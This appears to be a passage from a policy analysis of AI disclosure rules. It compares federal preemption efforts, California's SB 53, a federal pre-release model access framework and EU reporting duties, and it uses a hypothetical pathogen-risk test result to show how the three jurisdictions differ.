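The draft has not become law. Government Executive's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Obernolte and Trahan could reintroduce theirs, and having a sponsor in each party may help. But the president can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, and a Democratic majority can refuse to pass one that overrides them. State laws stay in force during a stalemate.

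### One rulebook or many

Companies that want a single federal law say they cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, and the president's order adds that start-ups suffer most. The complaint is serious for businesses that sell hiring or lending software, because states regulate those uses quite differently.

The argument that differing state laws burden companies is weaker for frontier safety disclosures, because the three state laws are nearly identical and mostly apply to large companies. Where they differ, a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere, for example by meeting New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

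A better argument for federal rules on this subject is that judging whether a pathogen test is alarming may require classified knowledge and specialist laboratories, which the federal government has and a state emergency office does not. Three state agencies could also interpret the same words differently, leaving a developer to guess which interpretation to follow.

State officials reply that they are protecting their residents while Congress does nothing. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), the California Attorney General promised to oppose preemption "on any front". States have also learned from each other, as Illinois did when it took California's law and added audits. The order does not seem to have discouraged them much, since ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI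 six months after it was issued.

Some supporters of a national standard do not oppose transparency laws. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president's order, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The order does not make that distinction. It tells White House advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres or government purchasing, but makes no such exception for transparency laws.

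A federal minimum standard would address much of the industry's complaint with little harm to the public. Developers could use one form and report incidents to one place, while states could still require more. California is partly prepared for this because SB 53 already lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reports.

### What Washington learns and does not publish

While federal agencies were opposing state rules, the federal government was also seeking more information about new models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

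Companies may not feel free to refuse federal requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

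Early access to a model could give federal officials better evidence than any state receives. Under SB 53, developers send California summaries of their own tests, but federal experts with access to the model could rerun the pathogen test and check the score before the model is released to the public.

The public has learned very little about this arrangement. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November. Secrecy makes sense for test questions and transcripts that could help an attacker, but a list of the participating companies or the general criteria for holding back a model seem less useful to one. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing developers alike, or whether a model's release means it passed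 a test.

Journalists and researchers can ask for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, but the Act exempts classified material and confidential business information. Much of what a developer hands over would fall into one of those categories.

Federal secrecy could also reduce what developers publish under state law. California's SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law. If federal experts found a weakness that let novices get pathogen instructions, the developer might have to leave it out of its public report, or might claim that it had to. California's attorney general could demand the unredacted text, but would have trouble disputing a federal agency's view of what endangers national security.

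### Disclosure across borders

Within the United States, the Supreme Court can eventually decide whether a federal or a state rule applies. No court or agency has that power over both US and EU authorities. The EU's high-risk rules will require the provider of a hiring tool to look for bias in its data and reduce it, and the FTC cannot preempt a European law. A provider selling in both markets would have to tell its American customers about the bias adjustment or build two versions of the tool.

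The duties of the developer in the pathogen example show how differently three governments approach the same model. The table assumes that it is a large developer based in the US and that it signed the EU's Code of Practice:

| | Brussels | Sacramento | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Training-data summary; summary of the model report, if necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Safety framework; risk summaries for each new model; another training-data summary | No general duty |
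| Given in confidence | Full model report; answers to information requests | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents | The model itself, under the voluntary framework |
| Timing for a new model | Report due by release, with a short extension in some cases | Public report due by release | Access up to 30 days before release |
| Means of pressure | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Export controls |

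The US federal government could know about the pathogen problem a month before anyone else outside the company. The EU would get the fullest written account, including the method and sample answers. Only California clearly requires the developer to tell the public about the result. The report goes on a website, so people in Paris can read it too.

A strict publication rule in one place can raise the standard everywhere. Companies also save work by writing for several regulators at once, as OpenAI did when it used one governance framework to explain its compliance with both SB 53 and the EU's Code. But the strictest demands often don't change what companies publish, because the information is submitted confidentially. The EU's full model report, for example, goes only to the AI Office.

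Even a strict duty to publish may change little if nobody enforces it. The EU's template calls for a list of scraped websites, which California's training-data law does not require. Providers were still leaving that list out in August 2026, so neither Europeans nor Californians had gained anything from the stricter European rule.

Sometimes one government forbids what another requires. The US Supreme Court faced such a conflict over ordinary evidence in *Aérospatiale* (1987). It held that a French law against handing over documents did not take away a US court's power to order a French company to produce them, and it told courts to weigh both countries' interests. A European court could likewise refuse to treat an American secrecy order as decisive.

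The rules already tend to favor keeping dangerous test results secret. If the federal government prohibited the developer from sharing transcripts of its pathogen tests, SB 53 would let the developer omit them from its public report. The EU's Code also accepts redactions that national security law requires, so the AI Office might receive a report without its most important pages.
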